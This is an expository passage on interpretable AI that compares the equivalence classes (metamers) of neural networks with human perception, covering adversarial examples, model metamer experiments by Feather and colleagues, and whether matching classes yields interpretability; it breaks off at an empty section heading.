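# Interpretable AI through comparison of model and human perception

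## Equivalence classes, metamers and the levels at which two systems can match

Research on interpretable AI tries to make artificial neural networks, the systems behind most current image and speech recognition, understandable to the people who build and use them. One branch compares these networks with human perception. Researchers find out which images or sounds a network treats as the same and which ones people do, then check how far the two groupings agree. The idea is that a network would be easier to interpret if it grouped images or sounds as people do.

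Since before neural networks existed, vision scientists have used pairs of stimuli that differ physically but look identical to learn what the visual system discards. Applying this method to networks requires some vocabulary. It also raises a question that recurs throughout the subject, which is how much we can learn about two systems' internal workings from their agreement about which stimuli are the same.

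### A network as a chain of stages

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Each stage of the network computes a new list from the previous one. In a classifier, the last list holds one score for each label ("dog", "teapot"). The numbers a stage produces are its activations, and the whole pattern of activations for a given input is the stage's representation of that input. Neuroscientists also use "representation" for the pattern of activity that a stimulus produces in a population of neurons.

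A stage maps an input x to activations f(x). Two inputs x and x′ are equivalent at that stage if f(x) = f(x′), and the equivalence class of x is the set of all inputs equivalent to it. Suppose a toy network's first stage adds two pixel values and its second stage registers only whether the sum exceeds 6. The inputs (3, 5) and (4, 4) both sum to 8, so they are equivalent at both stages. The input (9, 9) sums to 18, so it is in a different class at the first stage but in the same class as the other two at the second.

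Classes can merge like this from one stage to the next, but they cannot split. The second stage applies an operation g to the output of the first, so f₂(x) = g(f₁(x)). If f₁(x) = f₁(x′), g receives the same input in both cases and must return the same result. No later stage of the toy network can recover whether the 8 came from (3, 5) or from (4, 4). Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, state this rule for feedforward networks, in which signals run only from input to output. Many modern networks also contain residual connections, shortcuts that carry activations around a stage, so a distinction lost on one branch can survive on the other. The rule holds again where the branches rejoin, so Feather and colleagues worked only with those junctions.

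Vision scientists make the same assumption about the brain and call it the data-processing inequality. Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* that this assumption still allows feedback from later brain areas to earlier ones, as long as the feedback adds no information about the current stimulus.

An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a system's response unchanged. Moving from one member of an equivalence class to another is such a change, so listing a system's equivalence classes gives the same information as listing its invariances. Perception depends on having the right invariances. Freeman and Ziemba (2011), in *Unwrapping the Ventral Stream*, give the example of a person who picks up an apple from a table and still recognises it in the hand, although its position, size and surroundings have changed. They pair invariance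 with selectivity, the ability to register what does matter for identity. Invariance alone is not enough for recognition, since a network that gave the same output for every image would be invariant to every change but could not recognise anything.

### Metamers, from colour to sound

Metamers are physically different stimuli that a given system treats as the same. Colour is the classic example. In a simplified version, light has only three wavelengths, so three intensities describe any light completely, and the eye has only two receptors. One receptor responds to the first two wavelengths, with sensitivities (1, 1, 0), and the other responds to the last two, with sensitivities (0, 1, 1). A receptor's response is the sum of the three intensities, each multiplied by the receptor's sensitivity to that wavelength.

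The light (1, 0, 1), a mixture of the first and third wavelengths, gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 in one receptor and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 in the other. The light (0, 1, 0) contains only the middle wavelength and also gives 1 in each receptor. The two lights have no wavelength in common, but they are metamers for this eye because both produce the response (1, 1). Every light of the form (t, 1 − t, t) with t between 0 and 1 produces the same response, and together these lights make up the equivalence class. Whether two lights are metamers depends on the system. An eye with an additional receptor of sensitivity (0, 0, 1) would tell these two apart, while an eye that had lost the (0, 1, 1) receptor would also confuse them with (1, 0, 0).

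The same logic applies to real lights, which have continuous spectra, and to human eyes, most of which have three types of colour receptor, the cones. According to the history that Broderick and colleagues give, Newton noted that a mixture of wavelengths can produce the same colour as a single one. The perceptual meaning of the word "metamer" goes back to a 1919 chapter by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. Scientists inferred from the pattern of matches that vision reduces every light to three numbers, more than a century before physiologists directly confirmed the three classes of cone. Much of the method's appeal is that it led to a correct conclusion about how the eye works using only a record of what people could not distinguish.

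Later researchers applied the idea to stimuli with more structure. A visual texture such as gravel or fur looks much the same from patch to patch although the details differ, which suggests that the visual system keeps summary statistics and loses the exact arrangement. *Sound texture perception via statistics of the auditory periphery* (McDermott and Simoncelli, 2011) extended this idea to "sound textures" such as rainstorms, insect swarms and galloping horses, using a model that builds on an earlier one of visual texture. *A two-stage spectral model for sound texture perception* recounts that noise adjusted until its statistics match those of a recording can reproduce many natural sound textures.

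Peripheral vision, which loses spatial detail, was a harder test of the method. In *Metamers of the ventral stream*, Freeman and Simoncelli (2011) built a model that averages image features over regions that grow with distance from the centre of gaze, and synthesised images with matching averages. Observers could not tell two such images apart when the regions were up to about half as wide as their distance from the centre of gaze, which suggested that this averaging happens in visual area V2. But the observers compared synthetic images only with each other. In *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) repeated the test with the original photographs included, and all participants could tell the synthetic images from the originals at that region size. For photographs with faces, buildings or long edges, the regions had to shrink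 to an estimated 0.22 of the distance from the centre of gaze before participants could no longer see the difference.

Wallis and colleagues illustrate the problem with white noise. Two patches of noise matched to the average brightness and contrast of a landscape are hard to tell from each other but easy to tell from the landscape. A model that measures only brightness and contrast puts all three images in one class, while human observers separate the landscape from the patches. Broderick and colleagues found the same discrepancy with a simpler model of peripheral vision. The model's regions could be nearly four times as large before observers could tell the images apart when they compared two images synthesized from noise as when they compared a synthesized image with the original. They think this happens because synthesis from noise samples only a small part of the model's equivalence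 class. The same problem could affect any study that draws conclusions about a whole class from a handful of synthetic stimuli.

### Three senses of "the same" for people

Two inputs are the same to a network at a given stage if f(x) = f(x′) at that stage. There are several criteria for sameness in people, and Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) observe in *MAME* that the definition of equivalence changes from study to study.

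Two stimuli can be indistinguishable in appearance. Experimenters often test this with an ABX task, in which a participant views two images, then a third that is identical to one of them, and says which one it matches. Participants who do no better than guessing cannot tell the two images apart. Two stimuli can also belong to the same category but be easy to tell apart, like photographs of two different dogs. They can also evoke the same neural response at some stage of the sensory pathway.

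If every neuron at a stage responds identically to two stimuli, and everything the brain learns about them must pass through that stage, then they will look or sound identical. *Distinguishing Fine Structure and Summary Representation of Sound Textures from Neural Activity* identifies this as the basic assumption behind the statistical models of hearing. The reverse inference is less safe, because two stimuli that look identical may still produce different responses in the cones, with the difference lost at a later stage. Two stimuli can also produce equal brain scans without producing equal neural responses, because a scan pools the activity of a great many neurons.

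A longer or larger stimulus can improve people's judgments of kind while worsening their judgments of detail. In *Summary statistics in auditory perception*, McDermott, Schemitsch and Simoncelli played listeners excerpts of sound textures. With longer excerpts, listeners got better at telling different textures apart but worse at telling apart two examples of the same texture. *Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision* reports the same pattern for visual textures as the stimulus grows in size. Whether human perception is more or less invariant in these experiments therefore depends on which judgment participants are asked to make.

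Feather and colleagues chose category as their criterion, but it is debatable which criterion is fair to a network. People judging whether two images look the same can use any difference that any part of the visual system registers, whereas most networks in this research have learned a single task, such as naming objects. A network could therefore capture everything people use to name objects and still fail a test of appearance. Judging by category is lenient, however, because an image can look badly distorted and still pass if viewers can name it.

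Human judgments are also hard to treat as equivalence classes, because equivalence must be transitive. If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Human discrimination is noisy, so a viewer may fail to tell one grey from a slightly lighter one, and that one from a third that is lighter still, yet easily tell the first from the third. Broderick and colleagues restrict transitivity to the idealised case in which information is lost without noise. Experimenters therefore work with thresholds. They make a similar compromise with networks, accepting a close match because a synthetic image rarely reproduces a set of activations exactly.

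### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration, usually imperceptible to people, that changes a network's answer. Someone who knows the network's parameters can compute which tiny adjustment to each pixel moves the output furthest from the correct label.

Such images show a network making a distinction that people do not make. The opposite failure occurs when a network treats two stimuli as the same but people find them different. Researchers test for this with model metamers, synthetic stimuli that produce nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen stage of a network. MIT News' *Differences between deep neural networks and human perception* (2019) describes the two kinds of stimulus as complementary.

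Adversarial training is a remedy for the first failure. Each training step alters the training images in ways that cause the current network to make errors, then adjusts its parameters so that it labels the altered images correctly. Researchers call the result a robust model and still debate why the procedure works. The training makes the network treat as the same some images that people already treat as the same, but it does not necessarily remove groupings that people do not share. Before running their experiments, Feather and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious whether robustness would reduce a network's surplus invariances.

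### Behaviour, representation and mechanism

The British neuroscientist David Marr (1945–1980) held that a complete explanation of an information-processing system must cover three levels. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents its inputs and outputs and what steps turn one into the other. The implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register and a shopkeeper with a pencil compute the same sums, but the register may use binary numbers and electronic circuits while the shopkeeper carries digits across decimal columns.

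Comparisons between networks and people use slightly different levels from Marr's. Functional alignment is a match in behaviour, where both systems treat the same stimuli as the same and the same stimuli as different, whatever goes on inside. Representational alignment is a match in similarity structure, meaning that stimuli which evoke similar patterns of activity in one system also do so in the other, and likewise for dissimilar patterns. *Representational geometry* characterises a representation by the distances between all pairs of response patterns. Mechanistic alignment is a match in the internal steps and parts that produce the behaviour, so it covers much of Marr's algorithmic level as well as his implementational one.

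Variants of the two-receptor eye show how two systems can match at one level but not at another. Call the original eye A. Eye B is the same except that its second receptor is ten times as sensitive. Eye C has the same receptors as eye A and a further stage that passes on only the sum and the difference of their responses.

| Light | Eye A | Eye B | Eye C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 10) | (2, 0) |
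| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 10) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | (1, −1) |

All three eyes confuse the same lights, so they are functionally aligned. Leaving noise aside, no experiment that tests only whether two lights look the same could tell the eyes apart. But their representations do not all have the same similarity structure. In eye A, the lights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are equally far from the metameric pair, while in eye B, (1, 0, 0) is ten times as far from it as (0, 0, 1). Eye C has the same similarity structure as eye A, with every distance multiplied by √2, but it has a stage of addition and subtraction that eye A lacks.

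Real colour matching has the same limits. The matches showed that vision keeps three numbers per light, but by themselves they fit many different sets of three receptors, just as the matches in the toy case fit both eye A and eye C. They also don't indicate how different two non-matching colours will look, a limit that Broderick and colleagues stress for metamers in general. Mismatches between systems are stronger evidence. If two systems group stimuli differently, something inside them must differ, and the stimuli they group differently can help to locate the difference.

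### Two meanings of "interpretable"

A network can be interpretable in the sense that a person can predict what it will do, including where it will fail and which inputs it will confuse, or in the sense that a person understands how it arrives at its output. People often have one without the other. Drivers can predict what a car will do when they brake without knowing how the hydraulics work, and an engineer who has every parameter of a large network may be unable to predict how it will label the next photograph. Research on metamers in networks tends to appeal to understanding. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), for example, connects metamers to the debate on explainability and describes its main goal as understanding a network's internal processing. But a metamer experiment measures which stimuli people and the network each treat as the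 same, and that bears more directly on prediction.

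## The argument from matching classes to interpretability

### The proposal in its two versions

Kamao and colleagues proposed that matching classes could help make AI interpretable. They developed a method in which a participant's answers steer the generation of the next test image. They use "metameric space" for the images that a system treats as equivalent to a reference image. In the abstract of the first version of their paper, from March 2025, they write that a model whose metameric space completely matched the human one would achieve functional alignment with humans. They end the abstract by saying that their method has "the potential to contribute to developing interpretable AI".

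The abstract of the later version (2026) drops the claim about interpretable AI, although the conclusion still recommends the method "for advancing interpretable AI". Neither version's discussion contains an argument from functional alignment to interpretability. The claim about functional alignment is true almost by definition, so the step to interpretability is the one that needs an argument.

The introduction to the first version comes closest to giving such an argument. Kamao and colleagues reason that if a system gives the same output for physically different inputs, those inputs must share some factors to which the system is sensitive, and that finding these factors would show what the system computes. Their example is the discovery that human colour vision relies on three types of sensor. This is a good reason to study a model's metamers, but it doesn't explain why it would help for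 them to match people's, since the metamers of a very inhuman model could be just as informative about what that model computes.

### A reconstruction of the missing argument

A match might help by letting people predict what a model will do. Kamao and colleagues do not make the argument that follows, which is a reconstruction based on this idea.

Let h(x) be what a person perceives when shown stimulus x, and let f(x) be the model's response to x, either at its output or at some earlier stage. Two conditions together make up a perfect match:

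- **No extra distinctions:** whenever h(x) = h(x′), f(x) = f(x′). Whatever looks the same to people is the same to the model.
- **No extra groupings:** whenever f(x) = f(x′), h(x) = h(x′). Whatever is the same to the model looks the same to people.

If the model draws no extra distinctions, then f is a function of h: there is a rule g with f(x) = g(h(x)) for every stimulus x. We can construct g by picking, for each percept p, a stimulus x that produces it and setting g(p) = f(x). Any other stimulus x′ with the same percept would give the same value, because h(x) = h(x′) guarantees f(x) = f(x′). Conversely, if f(x) = g(h(x)) for every x, then stimuli with equal percepts get equal responses.

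If the model also makes no extra groupings, g is one-to-one. Suppose g gives the same value for two percepts, p = h(x) and q = h(y). Then f(x) = f(y), so h(x) = h(y) by the condition, and p = q. The model's response is therefore a relabelling of human percepts, and anyone who knew g could recover the percept from the response.

Five stimuli are enough to show how one condition can hold without another. The numbers below are arbitrary labels for responses, so 20 does not represent twice as much as 10.

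| Stimulus | Percept | Category | Matching model | Splitting model | Merging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | p₁ | dog | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The same photograph, imperceptibly altered | p₁ | dog | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Photograph of a teapot | p₂ | teapot | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One patch of noise | p₃ | noise | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| A visibly different patch of noise | p₄ | noise | 40 | 40 | 40 |

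For the matching model, g maps p₁ to 10, p₂ to 20, p₃ to 30 and p₄ to 40, and it is invertible. No g exists for the splitting model, because g(p₁) would have to be both 10 and 50. For the merging model, g maps both p₁ and p₃ to 10, so it is not invertible, because the stimulus behind a response of 10 could be either a dog or a patch of noise.

Someone who predicts a model's response by looking at the stimulus applies a rule to the percept. With the splitting model, any such rule gives a single answer for p₁, so it must be wrong about one of the two dog photographs. Neither more practice with the model nor an explanation in terms of what people can see would help, because people cannot see what causes the difference. If a model draws no extra distinctions, this failure cannot occur, and a person who has seen the response to one stimulus knows the response to every stimulus that looks the same.

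The formula f(x) = g(h(x)) has the same form as the rule for successive stages of a network. Judged only by its responses, a model without extra distinctions could be one more stage attached to the end of human perception, but it need not contain anything that resembles human perception.

### What adversarial examples and model metamers test

Adversarial examples violate the condition of no extra distinctions, and model metamers test whether the model groups stimuli that people separate. Feather and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a diagram of all possible stimuli. One region contains the stimuli that people put in the same class as a reference stimulus, and another contains the stimuli that the model puts in that class. Any part of the model's region outside the human region contains metamers that people will misclassify.

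*Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, an earlier paper from the same line of work, treats human recognition of a model's metamers as a necessary condition for the model to replicate human representations. If the model groups together only stimuli that people also group together, people must perceive a metamer and its natural counterpart as the same. One unrecognisable metamer shows that the model fails this condition, but testing cannot prove that a model meets it, because each class contains far more stimuli than anyone can test.

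The two failures are easiest to separate at intermediate stages, because an adversarial example usually involves both at the final label. When a small alteration changes a network's label for a photograph from "dog" to "teapot", the altered photograph also gets the same label as real teapots, which look nothing like it. The splitting model in the table avoids this only because it has a spare response, 50, for the altered photograph, whereas a classifier with a fixed list of labels has to reuse one of them.

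A classifier's final label also cannot match human perception if the criterion is appearance. A network with 1,000 labels sorts images into at most 1,000 classes, but people can tell far more than 1,000 images apart. The network groups photographs of different dogs because its designers trained it to. A test by appearance therefore only makes sense at an earlier stage of the network.

Suppose that one intermediate stage matched human perception perfectly and that everything the output depends on passed through it. Classes can merge but not split from one stage to the next. Earlier stages could therefore draw distinctions that people do not, but they could not group inputs that people tell apart. Later stages could group such inputs, but they could not distinguish inputs that people perceive as the same. Differences that people cannot perceive therefore could not affect the network's final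 answer, though that answer might still be less fine-grained than human perception.

### Why extra groupings spoil predictions

The reconstruction so far leaves out how people generalise, which is why extra groupings look harmless on it. The merging model still follows a rule g, so a person with a perfect memory could learn that the patch of noise with percept p₃ gets the response 10 and the other patch gets 40. In practice people do not memorise patches of noise. They see that an image is noise and expect the model to respond as it does to noise in general.

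That expectation must fail for one of the noise patches in the merging model, because a person sees both as noise but the model responds to them differently. When the prediction starts from the category, the model's extra grouping of a dog with one noise patch appears as an extra distinction between the two patches. No rule of the form "if it is a dog, then 10; if it is noise, then 40" can correctly predict the responses to all five stimuli.

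Such images exist for real networks. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), summarising experiments by Feather and colleagues, reports that metamers from deep layers resembled noise and that people classified them at close to chance. Jenelle Feather told MIT News that such stimuli lack features a person could use to identify the object or word. A person asked to guess the network's label for one of these images has no reason to say "dog".

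How much this matters depends on which inputs a model will receive. Researchers have to synthesise these stimuli, so someone who only wants to know how a network will label holiday photographs may never come across one. But a synthetic metamer shows that something other than the visible dog is sufficient for the network's response. Natural images might contain the same thing, and a person would have no warning of it.

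### What a perfect match leaves open

Even if a model makes no extra distinctions and no extra groupings, a person would often be unable to predict its response to a new photograph. The first condition only guarantees the same response to stimuli that look the same to the person, and nearly every new photograph produces a new percept. Knowing the response to one photograph of a dog therefore doesn't help the person predict the response to the next one unless g also gives similar responses to similar percepts.

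A model can match people's classes without matching their distances, just as the two-receptor eyes A and B confuse the same lights but differ in their distances. The model's response to a spaniel could be closer to its response to a teapot than to its response to another spaniel. People generalise from similar cases, so such a model would constantly mislead them even if its classes matched theirs perfectly.

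The form of g is open too. With four percepts and four responses there are 24 one-to-one rules, and with 20 of each there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, all of which give a perfect match. A few follow a pattern that a person could state in a sentence, but most are arbitrary lists that a person could only learn item by item. The matching model in the table happens to follow a simple pattern, in which a response of 30 or more means noise. If the teapot and the first patch of noise swapped responses, the match would still be perfect, but the noise responses would be 20 and 40 and the teapot's would be 30, so no single cut-off would separate noise from the rest.

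A match also doesn't establish how a model computes its outputs, since two networks can have identical outputs and quite different internal computations. So the reconstruction supports interpretability only in the sense of prediction, and even that also depends on distances and on a g simple enough to learn. It gives almost no support to the claim that people would understand how the model works.

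### A definition that asks for more than prediction

Some interpretability researchers think prediction is not enough for interpretability. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose four conditions that a model must meet to be interpretable to a particular user. They call these conditions symmetries, meaning transformations that preserve some structure.

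Inference equivariance is their condition about prediction. A translation puts the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms. The user must then get the same answer by translating the model's output as by translating the input and working out the answer alone. An earlier paper, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model with two binary features that a user reads as "one" and "red", and an output that the user reads as "even". A zero that is not red has the features (0, 0), and the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". The user translates (0, 0) as "not a one, not red" and, knowing some arithmetic, also concludes that the number is even.

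In 2025 Barbiero and colleagues defined interpretability by this condition alone. They acknowledged that this makes any function interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a suitable user. By 2026 Barbiero and colleagues held that predicting a model's outputs is "essential (but not enough)", partly because a user who can predict the outputs may still not understand the model's internal behaviour. That objection applies to the argument from matching classes, which shows only that a user can predict the outputs.

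Barbiero and colleagues' condition of information invariance is close to the factorisation f(x) = g(h(x)). It requires a compressed variable Z such that I(Y; X | Z) = 0, which means that once Z is known, the input X carries no further information about the output Y. The human percept h(x) would correspond to Z. But at this point they allow Z to be any sufficient compression, including a hidden layer that nobody can read, whereas the reconstruction requires Z to be something people perceive.

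Both papers favor compression because it makes predictions possible to check. An image of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Nobody could check that many cases, although the number is far below the usual estimate of around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, which both papers say it exceeds. With a compressed variable, one check covers every input that has the same value of Z. Human percepts would help less than this suggests, because people can perceive an enormous number of different images.

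Concept-closure invariance requires the model's variables to mean what the user's words mean. For Barbiero and colleagues, a concept pairs a set of descriptions with a set of objects. The objects are exactly those that fit all the descriptions, and the descriptions are exactly those that fit all the objects. Translating "black" as "noir" preserves the set of objects, while translating it as "un" does not. A perfect match of classes partly meets the requirement, because inverting g translates each model response into a percept. But "black" applies to many percepts, and a match does not guarantee that any variable in the model stands for blackness.

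The last condition, structural invariance, requires the model to belong to a family of functions that the user can reason with. In the paper's example, a model gives a high probability when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A researcher who can reason with sums that change slope at some point can reproduce this model, but a student who can only reason with weighted sums cannot, because any weighted sum has the same total over (1, 0) and (0, 1) as over (0, 0) and (1, 1). The model's outputs are high for the first pair and low for the second.

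This example also shows that matching classes do not guarantee interpretability. The student perceives both inputs without error, and the model's output depends only on those inputs, so the model makes no distinctions that the student doesn't. The model does give (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same output, although the student can tell them apart. If we add a second output that copies the first input, all four inputs get different responses. The model's classes then match the student's exactly, but the student still cannot predict the original output.

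Barbiero and colleagues rule out models that get from concepts to answers through an unconstrained deep network, because such a network has no well-defined structure for a user to reason with. By their definition, a deep network could share every equivalence class with human perception and still not be interpretable. Their definition is a proposal in a workshop position paper. They hypothesise that the four symmetries are sufficient and call on other researchers to validate this. A user who cares only about predicting labels for ordinary photographs could reasonably settle for less than the definition requires. Barbiero and colleagues also criticise mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal parts, for paying too little attention to shared concepts and compression. Comparisons with human perception might help more with those than with the structural condition.

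### Indistinguishability is not transitive

The reconstruction also assumes that human perception sorts stimuli into classes, but looking the same is not transitive. For example, if greys are numbered from 0 (black) to 100 (white) and a viewer can only tell two apart when they differ by at least three steps, then 50 looks the same as 52, and 52 looks the same as 54, but 50 looks different from 54. No function h can represent this, because h(50) = h(52) and h(52) = h(54) imply h(50) = h(54).

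Suppose the condition of no extra distinctions means that the model must respond identically to any two images that people cannot tell apart. Then it must respond identically to greys 0 and 2, to 2 and 4, and so on up to 98 and 100, so it cannot tell black from white. A photograph of a dog can likewise fade into a photograph of a teapot in steps too small to see. Only a model that gives the same response to every image meets the condition for every pair. Such a model has about as many extra groupings as a model can have, so no model can match people perfectly if sameness means pairwise indistinguishability.

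Matching is transitive for colour metamers because the cones respond identically to both lights. Transitivity fails when the visual system registers a difference that is too small to stand out from noise.

One repair is to work with thresholds and allow the model's responses to differ slightly when two stimuli are too similar for people to tell apart. If the model's score for "dog" may change by up to 0.02 at each step, it can still fall from 1 to 0 as a dog fades into a teapot over 50 steps. Experimenters have to choose the threshold. Kamao and colleagues, for instance, put it where participants answer 70.7% of trials correctly. A threshold marks out a region around one reference image. The regions around neighbouring references only partly overlap, so they do not divide the images into classes, and f is only approximately a function of h.

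Thresholds also affect which label changes count as faults. Somewhere between the dog and the teapot a classifier must switch labels, and if the steps are small enough, it switches between two images that nobody can tell apart. Any classifier that uses more than one label has pairs like this, however well it matches people. Adversarial examples are a problem because they change the label of images that people find clear. A sensible requirement would allow the switch only among images that people find ambiguous.

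A stricter definition of equivalence gives a true equivalence relation. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* introduces the "psychometric field", a function that gives the probability of a particular response for every pair of reference and comparison stimuli. Two stimuli could count as equivalent only if they have the same response probabilities against every possible comparison. Greys 50 and 52 are then not equivalent, even though they look the same side by side, because people can tell 54 from 50 but not from 52. This relation is transitive, and the factorisation holds exactly if h(x) is the full set of response probabilities for x.

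However, the number of trials needed to cover the field grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For colours that vary in two dimensions, ten values on each give 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. The classes also become so small that the condition that a model make no extra distinctions rules out very little. A model could respond quite differently to greys 50 and 52 without violating it, and by the same reasoning many adversarial alterations would count as legitimate distinctions.

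The other repair is to replace appearance with category. If each stimulus gets one name, chosen by the most common answer when viewers disagree, then having the same name is transitive, and the proof works with h(x) as the category. The classes are large enough to be useful, since a person who knows how the model labels dogs can predict its label for a new dog. But if the test covers every possible image, including the altered and synthetic ones that ordinary test sets leave out, a perfect match between a classifier's labels and human categories is the same as perfect accuracy, apart from the choice of names. Such a match doesn't limit how the network's earlier stages separate or group images within a category.

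## Showing people images that a model cannot tell apart

### Making a model metamer

Model metamers let researchers look for groupings that people do not share without having to guess in advance what those groupings are. To make one for a photograph, Feather and colleagues run the photograph through the network and record its activations A at one stage. The new image begins as white noise, in which every pixel has an independent random value, because noise does not favour one kind of object over another. They record the activations A′ that the noise produces at the same stage and compute the loss

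L = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. An exact match has a loss of 0. A program then works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, and moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it fastest. This is gradient descent, which engineers also use to train networks, but here the network's parameters stay fixed and only the image changes. Feather and colleagues take 24,000 steps for each metamer and halve the largest permitted step every 3,000.

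Suppose the earlier toy stage, which adds two pixel values, is given the photograph (3, 5), with an activation of 8, and the noise (6, 0), with an activation of 6. The loss is |8 − 6| / 8 = 0.25. Raising either pixel raises the sum by the same amount, so gradient descent raises both equally and stops at (7, 1). The sum now matches the photograph's, but the difference between the two pixels is still 6, as it was in the noise. Roughly the same thing happens in deep networks, though they are more complex. The search changes what the stage responds to and leaves much of the rest as it was in the noise. The finished metamer therefore has to contain a recognisable dog if the stage keeps everything that people use to recognise one, but if the stage keeps less, the metamer can match the photograph's activations and still look like noise.

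The match is never exact, so Feather and colleagues check each result in two ways. First, they compare the match with a null distribution, built from a million random pairs of training images or sounds, which shows how well the activations for unrelated stimuli match by chance. A metamer has to fall outside this distribution on two correlation measures and a signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio equals −20 log₁₀ L decibels, so a remaining mismatch of 10% gives 20 decibels and one of 1% gives 40. Second, the network must give the metamer the same label as the original. Very few stimuli passed the first check and failed the second.

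### How recognition changes with depth

The first experiment in the 2023 paper used five image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet50, ResNet101 and CORnet-S. All were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled categories. Each of 22 participants saw an image followed by a mask of noise, then clicked one of 16 icons to say what the image had shown. Someone guessing at random would be right 6.25% of the time.

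Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs, and people named them easily. People's accuracy then fell from stage to stage, nearly to chance at the last ones, although the networks still labelled the metamers as accurately as the photographs. People's wrong answers for late-stage metamers had no reliable pattern, such as mistaking dogs for bears. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019) had already reported that the later layers of ImageNet classifiers shared no invariances with people, while the earlier layers matched people somewhat better.

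Feather and colleagues found the same decline in speech. Their two networks took a cochleagram as input, which is modelled on the inner ear and shows sound energy over time and frequency. Twenty listeners heard two-second clips and typed the word spoken in the middle, choosing from a list of 793, so chance was about 0.13%. Late-stage metamers sounded like noise, and recognition dropped sharply.

Several plausible causes did not explain the failure. One was training with category labels, which children mostly do without. Self-supervised networks learn without labels, by producing similar representations for different crops of the same image, but people could barely recognise their late-stage metamers either. Another was texture, which image classifiers rely on more than people do. Feather and colleagues tested networks trained on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, which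 makes shape a better cue than texture, and found no improvement at any stage. Late-stage metamers were still unrecognisable in a further experiment with five networks trained on much more data, including two versions of CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions.

### Adversarial training and reduced aliasing

Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained image networks, and people recognised the metamers of each significantly more often than those of the standard network. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not help, so the gain came from choosing perturbations that fool the network. For auditory networks, perturbing the cochleagram during training helped more than perturbing the raw sound wave.

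Late-stage metamers from these networks were still harder to recognise than natural images. Feather and colleagues point out that the task also makes the metamers seem more recognisable than they are, because with only 16 options people can score above chance on badly distorted images.

Another remedy was to change how the architecture shrinks images. Many networks do this by keeping only every second or fourth value. Keeping every second value of the fine stripes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 gives 1, 1, 1, the same result as for a uniform patch of 1s. The stripes and the plain patch are then identical to the network, an error engineers call aliasing. Averaging neighbouring values first prevents the error in this example, because the stripes become 0.5 throughout while the plain patch stays at 1. LowpassAlexNet, a version of AlexNet with this kind of smoothing, had much more recognisable metamers at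 intermediate stages, but those from its final stages barely improved.

This result is useful for interpretability because it links a grouping that people do not share to a particular operation inside the network. Adversarial training improves the metamers more at late stages, but researchers do not know which internal change is responsible.

### What metamer recognition does and doesn't track

Robustness itself does not seem to make metamers recognisable. Across 26 image networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness to adversarial examples and human recognition of final-stage metamers, but most of it came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet, whose first stage imitates the primary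 visual cortex, were about equally robust, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers far more often.

Scores for predicting brain activity didn't reliably indicate how recognisable a network's metamers were either. For each of four visual areas in the primate brain, Feather and colleagues took the stage of each network that best predicted neural recordings and compared its score with the recognisability of its metamers. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.45, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. A moderate relationship in the higher areas is still possible, since 26 networks is a small sample and their brain scores were fairly similar. But for the inferior temporal cortex, where the correlation was 0.45, the data were reliable enough to show a correlation as high as 0.92. In hearing, the correlation across the whole auditory cortex was −0.06. A network can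 therefore be among the best predictors of brain responses to natural stimuli while grouping stimuli in ways that people do not.

Other networks were much better at predicting whether people would recognise a network's metamers. Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to all the other networks in the same modality and averaged how often they chose the correct label. Across 219 stages of image networks and 144 stages of sound networks, this average correlated with human recognition at 0.86 or higher in both modalities. Most of the invariances that people lack therefore seem to be specific to a single network, since networks that shared them would have recognised each other's metamers even when people could not. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to other networks as well as to people, which suggests that it removes some of these network-specific invariances.

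One could object that each person may have peculiar invariances too. If so, the experiments would have found a general property of recognition systems rather than a difference between networks and people. Nobody can check this by synthesising metamers for an individual person, because the method needs access to every internal response. Feather and colleagues reply that recognition systems need not have these invariances, since changes to training and architecture greatly reduced them in networks. This shows only that people could be free of them.

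They also suggest that the brain may not discard information the way a classifier does. It could keep an object's identity and pose along separate directions of one representation, so that a later stage can read off the identity while the pose is preserved. If so, a late classifier stage that keeps only what a single label requires is a poor model of any stage of human vision.

A good result on the test doesn't mean much by itself. A network that copied its input from stage to stage would pass perfectly, because each of its metamers would be identical to the original. But it could not recognise anything.

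### How a regulariser changes the verdict

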